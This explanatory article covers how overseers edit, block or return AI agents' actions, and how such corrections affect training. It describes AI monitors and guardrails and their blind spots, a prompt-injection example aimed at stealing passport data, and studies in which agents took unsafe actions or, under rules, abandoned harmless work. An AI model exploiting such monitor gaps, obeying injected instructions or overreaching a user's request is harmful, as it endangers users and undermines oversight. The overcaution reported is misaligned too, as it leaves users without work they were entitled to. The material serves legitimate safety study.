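# Partial overrides: when an overseer edits an AI agent's action instead of vetoing it

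## What it means to edit an action instead of vetoing it

An AI agent is a program that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might steer a robot arm, send an email, run a command on a server or pay a bill. Agents make mistakes, and some are hard to undo, so developers often add a check after the agent chooses an action and before the action takes effect. The person or program that does the checking is called the overseer.

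An overseer who disagrees with the agent can block its action. In many systems the overseer can also change the action and let the changed version run, as when a manager rewrites one line of an assistant's draft email and then sends it. This is called a partial override, an edit, or a correction. It is often more useful than a block because the work continues, but it is also harder to reason about because the result is partly the agent's choice and partly the overseer's. People who build and study these systems disagree about how an agent should learn from an edited action, whether a small edit leaves the task intact, and who is responsible for the result.

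### Proposals, edits, vetoes and takeovers

The proposed action is what the agent chose to do before anyone changed it, and the executed action is what took place. Control engineers make the same distinction under other names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the controller's output the "desired" input and what reaches the machine the "actual" input. A program called a safety filter sits between the two. It checks each desired input against the system's current state and replaces unsafe inputs with safe ones that are as close to the desired ones as safety allows.

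Any overseer fits that pattern, human or not. Write it as a function:

executed action = f(state, proposed action)

If f returns the proposed action unchanged, the overseer has approved it. If f returns a different action, the overseer has edited it. A veto is the most extreme edit, in which f returns "do nothing" and no part of the proposal survives. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards) already treat inaction as an action. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that "taking no action" is commonly one of the available actions, usually represented as a row of zeros. Doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a car at speed keeps moving even if no one steers it.

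A takeover is different because it lasts. The overseer acts in the agent's place for a stretch of time, and during that stretch the agent's proposals have no effect. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, write the standard version for robots with a gate g that is either 0 or 1:

executed action = g × (person's action) + (1 − g) × (robot's action)

The person sets g to 1 by grabbing the controls and back to 0 by letting go. The robot can also take control from the person, sometimes only for a moment. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) distinguishes systems in which the robot decides at each step whether to override its user from "traded control", in which the robot carries out a whole sub-task alone.

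Either a person or a machine can propose the action that the other edits. In an aircraft, the pilot proposes and a program corrects, while in a warehouse a machine may propose and a person correct. Shared autonomy is the general name for control in which a person's input and a machine's input jointly determine the action. The same few kinds of edit occur whether the person or the machine makes the correction.

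### The forms an edit takes

The simplest edit is a limit. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and the controller outputs 1.4. A clamp sends 1, the nearest value in range. Projection applies the same idea to a set of safe actions, replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one by some measure of distance. Flight envelope protection, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the real-world uses of safety filters, commonly works in a similar way. A pilot who pulls too hard on the stick gets the hardest pull the aircraft can take. In the motor example, the clamp would also have changed a command of 3 to 1. This is action aliasing, in which several different proposals lead to the same executed action, and anyone who sees only the 1 cannot tell which command was proposed.

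Projection picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one, which requires a way to measure distance between actions. Krasowski and colleagues point out that there may not be one when the actions are separate options instead of points on a scale. A fallback doesn't require a distance measure. When the filter classifies the proposed action as unsafe, it substitutes either a random safe action or one supplied by a backup controller, and the substitute need not be related to the proposal.

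The US Air Force uses a fallback of this kind on its F-16s. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. Some filters return control as soon as the system is safe again, while others latch, keeping the backup in charge until some release condition is met. A latched fallback is in effect a short takeover.

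Researchers now test wholesale replacement on software agents too, with a language model choosing the substitute. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an overseer model monitors an agent in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible action, the overseer can let the agent proceed or substitute a different action. It can intervene only once per run and cannot communicate with the agent, which receives the result of the substitute action and continues on its own. The reviewer model in *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) can approve a batch of proposed actions or replace the whole batch with a single action or a single reply to the user.

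Blending keeps something of both inputs. The usual formula is a weighted average:

executed action = (1 − α) × (person's action) + α × (robot's action)

Here α runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Blending is common in research on assistive and remotely driven robots, and the examples below come from the laboratory. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixes α at one half, so the operator's joypad and the obstacle-avoidance program count equally. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), α rises with the robot's confidence in its guess about the user's goal, but is capped at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control. Smith and colleagues compute the weight at every step, giving the person more control when their command points away from the robot's, when the robot is in unfamiliar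 territory, or when they push harder. If α drops to 0 while the person intervenes, the formula reduces to the takeover gate.

Averaging two sensible actions can produce a bad one. If one input steers a robot left around an obstacle and the other steers it right, weighting them equally sends the robot straight at the obstacle. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* points out more generally that a blended action may be worse than either original action.

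Adding a correction to an action is similar to blending, but it leaves the original action intact. Smith and colleagues describe a robot hand whose operator sends velocity commands for the wrist, which the system adds to the velocity that the robot's own program has chosen. Lane-keeping assistance in ordinary cars is a deployed example, in which a motor adds a light turning force to the driver's own steering.

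### Changing one argument of a tool call

Software agents mostly act through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and fill in its arguments. A call to a "send email" tool, for instance, might include a recipient, a subject and a body. An overseer can change one argument and leave the rest. There is seldom an obvious way to measure how far an edited call is from the original, since changing one digit of an amount or one letter of an address can make a very large difference.

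Agent-building platforms differ in whether they let reviewers edit an action. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documentation describes four choices for reviewers using its popular agent framework: approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer in place of the tool. Its example of an edit is changing an email's recipient before the email is sent. By default, the model then receives a note with the tool's result. The note explains that a reviewer replaced the call, that the model's original call was "not the one that executed", and that the model should not issue it again. Developers can reword the note or turn it off. LangChain also advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

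Anthropic offers developers building on its Claude models a similar set of options, including "approve with changes", for cases such as cleaning up a file path or adding a constraint. Hooks, small programs that run automatically before a tool does, can also allow, deny or modify a call, so the overseer making the edit need not be human. On Amazon's cloud, the options depend on the mechanism. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, plain user confirmation allows only a yes or no, while "return of control" hands the call to the developer's application, which may alter the parameters or reject it. *AgentClick* (2026) lets people edit more than a single argument. They can use a browser page to rewrite an agent's emails, plans and code before these take effect, and the system can save the corrections to the agent's memory for later sessions.

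Other products let the overseer veto an action but not edit it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes human review of a pending action as a decision to approve or reject. In March 2025 GitHub (2025) announced that users of its Copilot assistant in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could edit a suggested terminal command before running it. In current Copilot sessions, according to Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, users can only allow or skip such a command. To change it, they have to skip it and tell the agent what they want changed. Editable fields remain in some extension tools and in an older mode that Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027.

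### What goes into the training record

Many agents learn from what happens after they act, and a few terms from reinforcement learning are enough to explain why edits complicate this. The state, s, is the situation the agent faces, and the action, a, is what it does there. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions based on what it observes. After each action, the environment returns a next state, s′, and a reward, r, which is a number that scores how things went. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

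Rewards often arrive late, so many methods also train a critic, or value function. This is a learned estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. In one standard method the training program compares Q(s, a) with

r + γ × (the critic's estimate for the best action in s′)

and moves the first towards the second. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The raw material for all this is a pile of records of the form (s, a, r, s′). Credit is the part of an outcome that training attributes to a given action, and so reinforces or discourages, and the second slot of the record determines which action gets it.

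Without an overseer there is only one thing to write in that slot. After an edit there are two candidates. The reward and the next state both came from the executed action, but the policy produced the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways of filling in the record:

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | What followed the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | The same, less a penalty for needing correction |
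| Safe action | Executed | What followed the executed action |
| Both | One record for each | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

All four describe the same event with the same next state, the one that actually occurred, but they differ in what the agent learns from it.

### A $9,000 invoice

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's suppliers and can send money and close invoices. It is fairly similar to a real product, the agent described in Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, which reads invoices that arrive by email and drafts accounting entries that a human supervisor can confirm or change. Microsoft states that its agent does not post any documents to the accounts itself, so the imaginary agent has more power.

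An agent proposes to pay a supplier's $9,000 bill but enters the wrong bank account number. The overseer changes the amount to $6,000, leaves the account number as it is, and lets the payment go through. The agent then marks the invoice as settled. The supplier has received nothing, $6,000 is in the wrong account, and the company's books show no debt to the supplier.

Suppose the mistake comes to light and the agent's training program receives a low reward for the payment. The question of credit includes whether to record the payment as $9,000, the amount the agent chose, or $6,000, the amount that left the bank. The wrong account number appears in both versions, so either record will discourage that error to some degree, but it will also discourage an amount that may have been sound. The question also includes how to interpret the overseer's silence about the account number, which a learner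 could take as approval or as no information.

The overseer changed only one field, reducing the payment from $9,000 to $6,000, which looks like a small edit. But the agent then marked the invoice as settled, which would be right only if $6,000 was payment in full because the overseer had agreed a discount or struck out a disputed charge. If the overseer meant the $6,000 as a first instalment, the invoice should have stayed open. The agent may have known about the change and misread it, or it may have continued with a plan made for $9,000. It is unclear whether the edit adjusted the task or replaced it with another one that the agent was no longer carrying out.

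Someone has to answer for the loss. The agent supplied the account number, and the overseer, who had the payment on screen, corrected the amount and released it. Bank details are a known weak point. Microsoft notes that companies usually approve a vendor's account by phoning the vendor's finance department, and that auditors in many places require this. If the overseer had blocked the payment, the $6,000 would still be in the company's account. Does correcting one part of an action make the overseer responsible for the parts left unchanged? Does the agent's developer, or the company that deployed the agent, bear any of the loss?

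## Whether to correct an action, block it or send it back

The overseer of the payments agent changed $9,000 to $6,000 and released the payment. They could also have blocked it, or returned it to the agent with a note about the amount. Each response has serious defenders, who often have different systems in mind. There is usually time for an agent to reconsider an invoice payment, but not for a driver to reconsider an action while the car is moving.

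### The case for each response

The argument for correcting an action is that some systems have no safe way to pause. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that an AI agent can cause a crash by refusing to steer a car that is approaching an obstacle at high speed. Most guardrails for language models (programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs) can only flag and refuse, without specifying what the system should do next. In software, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may likewise leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

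Blocking requires the least judgment from the overseer, who only has to decide that an action is bad. An overseer who edits the action also has to know what would be better, and may have to answer for an action the agent never proposed. Vetoes are also easier to audit. Someone reading the log only has to check whether each blocked action should have been blocked. For an edit, they also have to check whether the replacement suited the circumstances and, if the action was changed to the nearest permitted one, whether some of the danger remained.

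A veto can also work with very little information. According to Anthropic, the classifier that checks tool calls in Claude Code, its coding agent, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tools' outputs. That may be enough to tell that deleting a folder goes beyond what the user asked for, but writing a better command would often require knowing what is in the folder.

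An agent knows its own plan, so if an overseer sends an action back, the agent can redo that step and adjust the later ones to match. If the overseer changes the step instead, later steps may still assume the original, as when the payments agent marked a part-paid invoice as settled. Feedback also helps when only part of a task is bad. Suppose an agent booking a flight reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to email the traveller's passport details to a stranger (a prompt injection). Abandoning the task would stop the theft but leave the flight unbooked. With feedback, the overseer can tell the agent to ignore the instruction and carry on booking.

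### How a correcting guardrail works

Pandya and colleagues build their guardrail, ReGuard, from an idea in control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines within limits. It starts with a failure margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure. For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the cart total. A negative margin means the failure has already happened.

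The next step is to look ahead. The safety value of a situation z (the agent's own picture of the world, built up from what it has read and done) is:

V(z) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum over time of ℓ(s)

The minimum is the closest the system comes to failure under a given way of acting. Taking the maximum means choosing the way of acting that keeps that closest point as far from failure as possible. If V(z) is negative, nothing the agent does from here can prevent the failure. Because V uses a minimum, good progress can't make up for a crash, the way it can with an ordinary critic that adds up rewards over time.

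The guardrail has to judge particular actions, so it uses a version of the value that takes an action as well:

Q(z, a) = the smaller of ℓ(s′) and the expected V(z′)

Here s′ and z′ are the state and the agent's picture of it after action a. Q therefore measures how close the system will come to failure if the agent takes this action now and the best possible recovery follows. All three parts of the guardrail come from Q:

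- The monitor computes Q for the action the agent proposes.
- The fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q.
- The switching rule executes the proposed action if its Q is above zero, and the fallback action otherwise.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and Q is 0.6 metres for steering left, 0.1 for steering right and −0.3 for going straight. If the agent proposes going straight, the guardrail steers left. If the agent proposes steering right, the guardrail allows it, even though steering left would leave more room. The guardrail intervenes only when the proposal would make failure unavoidable, and it then substitutes the safest action it can find, so it is a fallback rather than a projection.

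No one can calculate V exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model (Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters) to estimate Q by trial and error in a simulator. The model learned from simulated outcomes, such as collisions, rather than from human labels of which actions looked dangerous. Developers can put the guardrail around other agents without retraining them or accessing their internals.

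### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. A language model reads a text description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first tested how well each model could keep the car safe when driving alone. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, reached it in 39.5% and GPT-4o in 31.7%. A guardrail that received the car's true position as numbers reached it in 85.2%. ReGuard had trained on this task and the GPT models had not, so the gap mostly reflects the benefit of training on the consequences of actions.

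ReGuard's monitor overestimated its fallback's ability to recover. It correctly passed 99% of the actions from which the fallback recovered, but flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback failed to recover.

The researchers then used ReGuard to guard three Llama models of different sizes. For comparison, they trained a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, whose only response to danger was to stop. The stop-only monitor had the fewest failures of any guardrail, but the agent succeeded no more often with it than with no guardrail. The monitor avoided crashes by ending the simulation just before they happened, which a real car cannot do. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

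This is good evidence against relying on vetoes when there is no safe way to stop, but weaker evidence against vetoes in general, because the simulated car had no brakes. A slow warehouse robot that can halt safely would be a fairer test of vetoes.

Giving the stop-only monitor a fallback policy barely helped. One of the fallback policies tested had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, so the replacement actions were not the main problem. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it intervened, the crash was often unavoidable. An overseer that corrects actions has to detect danger early enough for the correction to work.

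The shopping experiment also had a deadline. An agent had to bring a cart under $50 before checkout, with at most five removals. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. A difference of two or three carts is too small to conclude much from, but GPT-4o's score suggests that a capable general model may sometimes find a good correction without special training.

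In the last experiment, ReGuard could only give advice. Another language model played a human driver, and ReGuard advised it when its intended move looked unsafe. One version of the driver had no particular attitude to advice, while the other did the opposite of what it was told unless the advice sounded urgent.

| Simulated driver | Reached goal, no advice | Reached goal, with ReGuard | Failed, no advice | Failed, with ReGuard |
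|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Responds only to urgency | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened at 62.1% of steps with the neutral driver and 72.4% with the driver who needed urgency. Its prompt contained the correct steering choice, so the experiment tested only whether it could persuade the driver. In a separate test with advice at every step, ReGuard brought the neutral driver to the goal in 84.9% of runs, compared with 82.4% for the same small model without the training. With the other driver, the figures were 53.3% with the training and 42.9% without it. Such advice is closer to sending an action back than to editing it, because the driver makes the final choice.

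The simulations are small and use language models from 2024 and 2025. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows when something has gone wrong, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many of the jobs agents do lack one. Measuring how far a car is from a wall is much easier than judging how close an email is to offending a customer. The guardrail enforces one fixed definition of failure, and it comes with no guarantee because its estimate of Q is learned.

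### Letting the agent try again

Software agents can usually wait, and the best evidence for feedback comes from them. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a detector for unsafe tool calls and connected it to two different responses. One ended the task when the detector found a problem. The other gave the agent the detector's analysis and let it continue. They tested both on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with prompt injections planted in them:

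| Agent | Response to a flagged action | User's tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No guard | 26.87% | 56.16% |
| GPT-4o | End the task | 20.79% | 0.95% |
| GPT-4o | Give feedback | 42.78% | 1.16% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No guard | 42.57% | 17.59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | End the task | 36.46% | 1.05% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Give feedback | 42.72% | 1.79% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as ending the task did, and GPT-4o completed about twice as much of its users' work with feedback. The comparison is imperfect because the version that ended tasks also had an extra filter on incoming text, but the filter alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

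The content of the feedback matters, because an agent that learns only that its action was unsafe has to guess what was wrong with it. On another benchmark, Mou and colleagues gave the Qwen agent either the detector's full analysis or only its safety rating. Attacks succeeded 7.00% of the time with the full analysis and 26.04% with the rating alone. The agent completed 58.12% of its tasks with the full analysis and 52.45% with the rating alone, which is almost exactly what it completed with no guard.

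Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, train a guard to choose between three responses: proceed, refuse or update. The guard refuses requests that are entirely harmful. When it chooses to update, it returns the plan to the agent with an explanation and checks the revised plan before anything runs. Across four agents and two kinds of prompt injection, the guard cut the average rate of successful attacks from 74.45% to 10.42% and raised the rate of completed tasks from 28.45% to 68.60%. Most updates (93.4%) were settled after one further revision.

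Sun and colleagues also ran the same system with an untrained model as the guard. It refused much more often, and about 5% of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only about 26% of their tasks. Teaching the guard to ask for revisions saved a lot of useful work but let roughly twice as many attacks through. An organisation that cares far more about attacks than about lost work could reasonably prefer the untrained guard.

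Two popular coding agents now work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. According to The Decoder, three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, return the agent to manual approval. In Cursor, the classifier sends the agent an explanation with the block. Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all, and that the agent can continue in a narrower or safer way after most blocks. These are the companies' own accounts, and a low interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

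### When feedback changes little

None of this helps if the overseer doesn't notice the problem. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) presents 45 computer tasks in which the user's request is harmless but there is a tempting unsafe way to carry it out. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also holds the history of other sites. Deleting everything would satisfy the request but also destroy records the user never mentioned.

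An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.2% of these tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guard, using Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that could block an action, explain why and allow two more attempts. Safe completions stayed at 62.2%, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, and the other 4.4% of runs ended when the agent ran out of attempts. The guard turned one unsafe completion into a safe one, halted another unsafe run and halted one run that had been completed safely without the guard.

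Detection seems to have been the weak point. The researchers also tested several guard models on single actions, and none correctly classified even 60% of those from these tasks. Editing would probably have done no better, since an overseer who sees nothing wrong with an action has no reason to change it.

Feedback does better when the mistakes are easy to check. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. Its guard looks for missing or invalid arguments, skipped steps and redundant calls. It can pass a call, block it or return corrective feedback, and after two failed retries it blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of the 151 scenarios that had failed without it into successes, and it wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 that had succeeded. Across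 six models, it raised overall scores by 2.8 to 7.7 points.

Most of the failures remained, but very little good work was lost. All six models' most common mistake was leaving out a tool call that the task needed. An overseer who only edits the arguments of proposed calls can't fix that, because there is no call to edit. An overseer who gives feedback can tell the agent what it skipped.

Agents can also overreact to being told no. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, turned 461 records of coding agents misbehaving into 15 rules, each with a safer alternative to the forbidden action. The rules are part of the agent's instructions, so they advise the agent before it acts rather than vetoing or editing its actions. Dai and Wang tested the rules with Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks that each contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The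 share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that succeeded completely rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

But in 55 of the 300 runs with the rules, reviewers found that the rules had kept the agent from finishing harmless work. In 29 of those runs, the rules had also prevented something bad. The agent often abandoned other steps because of a problem with one. Dai and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is getting the agent to continue safely once a rule applies. An edit avoids this failure because the work goes on without waiting for the agent to decide whether to continue.

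### Which response fits which situation

These experiments compare correcting an action against stopping it, and stopping it against giving feedback. None compares correcting against giving feedback on the same task, so the choice between those two rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Three conditions seem to matter most.

One factor is time pressure. Feedback takes time because the agent has to produce a new action and the overseer has to check it, and the car in the driving experiment covers five metres in half a second. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, note that having a robot make a new plan keeps the task useful but adds delay, and the new plan may still be unsafe. Blocking gives the overseer time to think if the agent can stop safely, but if it can't and delay is dangerous, the overseer has to correct the action and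 needs to have worked out the correction in advance.

Reversibility matters because an overseer can be wrong too. A mistaken edit to a draft, or to code with a saved earlier version, is easy to undo, so it makes sense to fix the problem directly. A mistaken edit to a bank transfer may be as permanent as the agent's original mistake, so the safer default is to hold such actions until someone has checked them. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, though, as when a cart checks out automatically or a legal deadline passes.

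The last condition for correcting an action is that the overseer knows a good replacement. A reviewer who sees that an email is addressed to the wrong Maria, and knows the right one, should change the address. An automatic check may detect that a customer number is missing but have no way to find it, so it can only send the call back to the agent or ask a person. If the goal itself is harmful, there is no good replacement, and the overseer should block the action.

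Overseers can also combine these responses. Naik and colleagues built a guard that first gives the agent feedback, then blocks the action, and then calls a person. In a vehicle, the overseer could let the agent revise a route while there is time and switch to the fallback only at the last moment when it would still work.

The $9,000 payment was hard to undo and could probably have waited a little, and the overseer had a reason for the lower amount that the agent may not have known. These facts favour holding the payment and sending it back with the reason, so that the agent could work out whether $6,000 settled the invoice or only part of it. Sending it back would not have fixed the wrong account number unless the agent or the overseer noticed it on the second pass.

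## Crediting the proposed action: the correction as part of the environment

After an overseer corrects an agent's action and lets it run, the training program has to record one action. It can record the action the agent proposed, along with the reward that followed the corrected one. This treats the overseer as part of the agent's environment. A driver can learn how far to turn a wheel with power steering without knowing how much force the motor adds. Similarly, the agent can learn what its proposals lead to without knowing which ones the overseer changed.

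Crediting the proposed action is convenient because the developer only has to place the overseer between the agent and its environment, and the learning algorithm runs unchanged. It also suits on-policy algorithms, which assume that the actions in their data came from the current policy. The proposals meet this assumption, but the corrections may be actions the policy would almost never choose.

A record that pairs the agent's proposed action with the next state is accurate if the critic is meant to describe the world with the overseer in it, because making that proposal in that state did lead to that result. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a critic trained on proposals "off-transition", since the recorded next state came from a different action. This objection holds if the critic is meant to describe the world without the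 overseer.

### The filtered decision process

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which includes states, actions, rewards r(s, a), a discount factor γ, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Some states are failures, such as collisions, which the agent must never reach.

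As with ReGuard, the filter has to look ahead, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Oh and colleagues therefore define a safe set, Ω*, as the largest set of states that the agent can stay inside forever without failing. In any state in Ω*, the safe actions are those certain to keep the system in Ω*.

A perfect filter, φ, is a rule that meets two conditions in every state in Ω*:

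- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the agent proposes.
- φ(s, a) = a if the proposed action is already safe.

Under the second condition, the filter intervenes only when it must. Neither condition specifies which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so projection and a backup controller can each satisfy both.

The filtered decision process is the original one with the filter placed inside it:

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

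P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

The corrected action determines the reward and the next state, while *a* still denotes the agent's proposed action. An algorithm learning in this process stores what Krasowski and colleagues call the naive record.

### A theorem about filtered learning

Many researchers have assumed that a filter limits how good an agent can eventually become. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not. They assume that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment's rules nor the filter changes over time. Their theorem has three parts:

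1. The system stays in Ω* throughout training, however bad the agent's proposals are.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
3. A policy that is within ε of the best possible on the filtered process is also within ε of the best safe policy on the original process, provided that it runs through the same filter.

In symbols, the third part is

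V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε for every state s in Ω*

where V(s) is the expected total discounted reward when the agent proposes and the filter corrects, and V*(s) is the most that any policy can achieve from s without ever risking failure.

The proof compares two searches. To find the best value in the filtered process, one searches over all proposals for the highest

r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × (the expected value of the next state)

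The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged. Searching over the agent's proposals therefore covers the same executed actions as searching over safe actions directly, and both searches have the same maximum. So the optimal value function with the filter in the environment satisfies the same Bellman equation as the optimal value function over safe policies. Because γ is less than 1, that equation has only one solution, and the two functions are equal.

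Both conditions on the filter matter. Suppose that actions from 0 to 1 are safe and the best is 0.7, but an overcautious filter allows nothing above 0.5. Training can never get the agent past 0.5. The agent also needs the filter after training, since it may have learned to make unsafe proposals that the filter turns into good actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that robots trained behind a filter with one common algorithm collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter.

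Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal among pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. No perfect filter was available, so they built two approximations. The first used a learned estimate of how safe the situation was. The second simulated the car taking the proposed action and then following a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely.

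The car had no safety violations with the simulating filter in five training runs on each task. With the learned estimate it had some, but fewer than with either of two unfiltered algorithms, one of which was designed to limit violations. The filtered agents' final returns (total rewards) were at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter learned much faster, plausibly because it spent no time on driving that would have ended in the wall.

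The theorem fits programs better than people because it requires an overseer that always responds the same way to the same state and proposal, and that changes only unsafe actions. A person reviewing invoices gets tired, hears about a discount over the phone, or rewrites an acceptable payment. If the agent can't observe the reason for an edit, the same proposal will seem to have different results on different days. An algorithm can average over this variation, but the guarantee about the best safe policy no longer applies.

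### Action aliasing

The theorem also leaves open how hard the best policy is to find. Suppose again that safe actions lie between 0 and 1, and that the filter uses projection. Proposals of 1.2 and 3.0 are then both executed as 1.0, earn the same reward and lead to the same next state. This is action aliasing, and Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove what it does to the critic. An accurate critic has to give both proposals the same value as 1.0:

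Q(s, 1.2) = Q(s, 3.0) = Q(s, 1.0)

The critic is flat everywhere above 1, so no small change to a proposal in that range raises its estimated value. This is a problem for the many algorithms that improve a policy by following the critic's slope, because they rely on such changes.

For example, suppose the best action is 0.7 and the reward is −(executed action − 0.7)². The last two columns of this table include a penalty for needing correction, which is explained below.

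| Proposed | Executed | Reward | Slope | Reward with penalty | Slope with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.04 | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.2 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | −0.09 | 0 | −2.09 | −2.0 |

An agent proposing 0.9 has a gradient to follow and lowers its proposal towards 0.7. An agent proposing 3.0 has no gradient, so it keeps proposing 3.0 and the filter keeps executing 1.0, although 0.7 would be better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes policies that are already close to the best on the filtered process, because the agent proposing 3.0 isn't close.

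Aliasing does no such harm if the best safe action is 1.0 itself. Every excessive proposal then becomes exactly the right action.

With several controls, the agent may lose only some of this information. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, each required to be between 0 and 1. Projection turns (1.5, 0.4) into (1, 0.4), so the agent can still learn whether to raise or lower the second number. But it turns both (1.5, 1.2) and (3, 2) into (1, 1), and small changes to either number in those proposals don't affect the result. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated quadrotor, a small drone that must keep its balance. They trained a critic for one fixed state and let a policy follow the critic's slope for 50 steps. The policy's proposals never reached the safe set, and projecting them did not give the best safe action.

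This problem is often milder in practice. The argument assumes an accurate critic, but real critics are neural networks with errors, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that those errors may leave some slope where there should be none. An agent that explores at random may also return to the safe range if its proposals are not too far outside it.

The payments agent could have a similar problem. Suppose the account number had been right, the supplier had agreed to a discount, and $6,000 had settled the bill. In the record, the proposal to pay $9,000 gets credit for this good outcome. That does no damage while the overseer checks every payment, but it gives the agent no reason to start proposing $6,000. The reward also doesn't account for the overseer's time.

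On a physical robot, a policy that keeps proposing actions its filter has to correct can be unsafe as well as wasteful. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot copy a reaching movement that passed through a ball it was supposed to avoid. The filter held the hand back, so the hand fell behind the movement and the policy reached forward again. The robot shook violently and knocked the ball away. Extra training with the filter switched on did not fix this, because the reward could be the same however far into the ball the policy tried to reach. An operator had to stop five of the ten trials.

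Mohnot and colleagues then penalised the policy for needing correction and gave it information about the filter's constraints. After that, no trial had to be stopped. In simulation, the changes cut the time spent violating constraints by 91% for one underlying controller and 21% for another, compared with training through the filter alone. They made both changes together, so these figures don't show the effect of the penalties alone.

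### Charging the agent for corrections

The usual remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

The weight w sets how much corrections matter relative to the task. With w = 0.5, a proposal of 1.2 gets a penalty of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, and a proposal of 3.0 gets a penalty of 0.5 × 2² = 2.0, so the two no longer score the same. As the table shows, the score now improves as the proposal moves back towards 1.0. Once the proposal is inside the safe range, the task reward moves it to 0.7.

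The critic adds up future penalties along with future rewards, so the agent also learns to avoid situations in which corrections are likely. For example, a car might slow down well before a bend, even while its speed is still safe.

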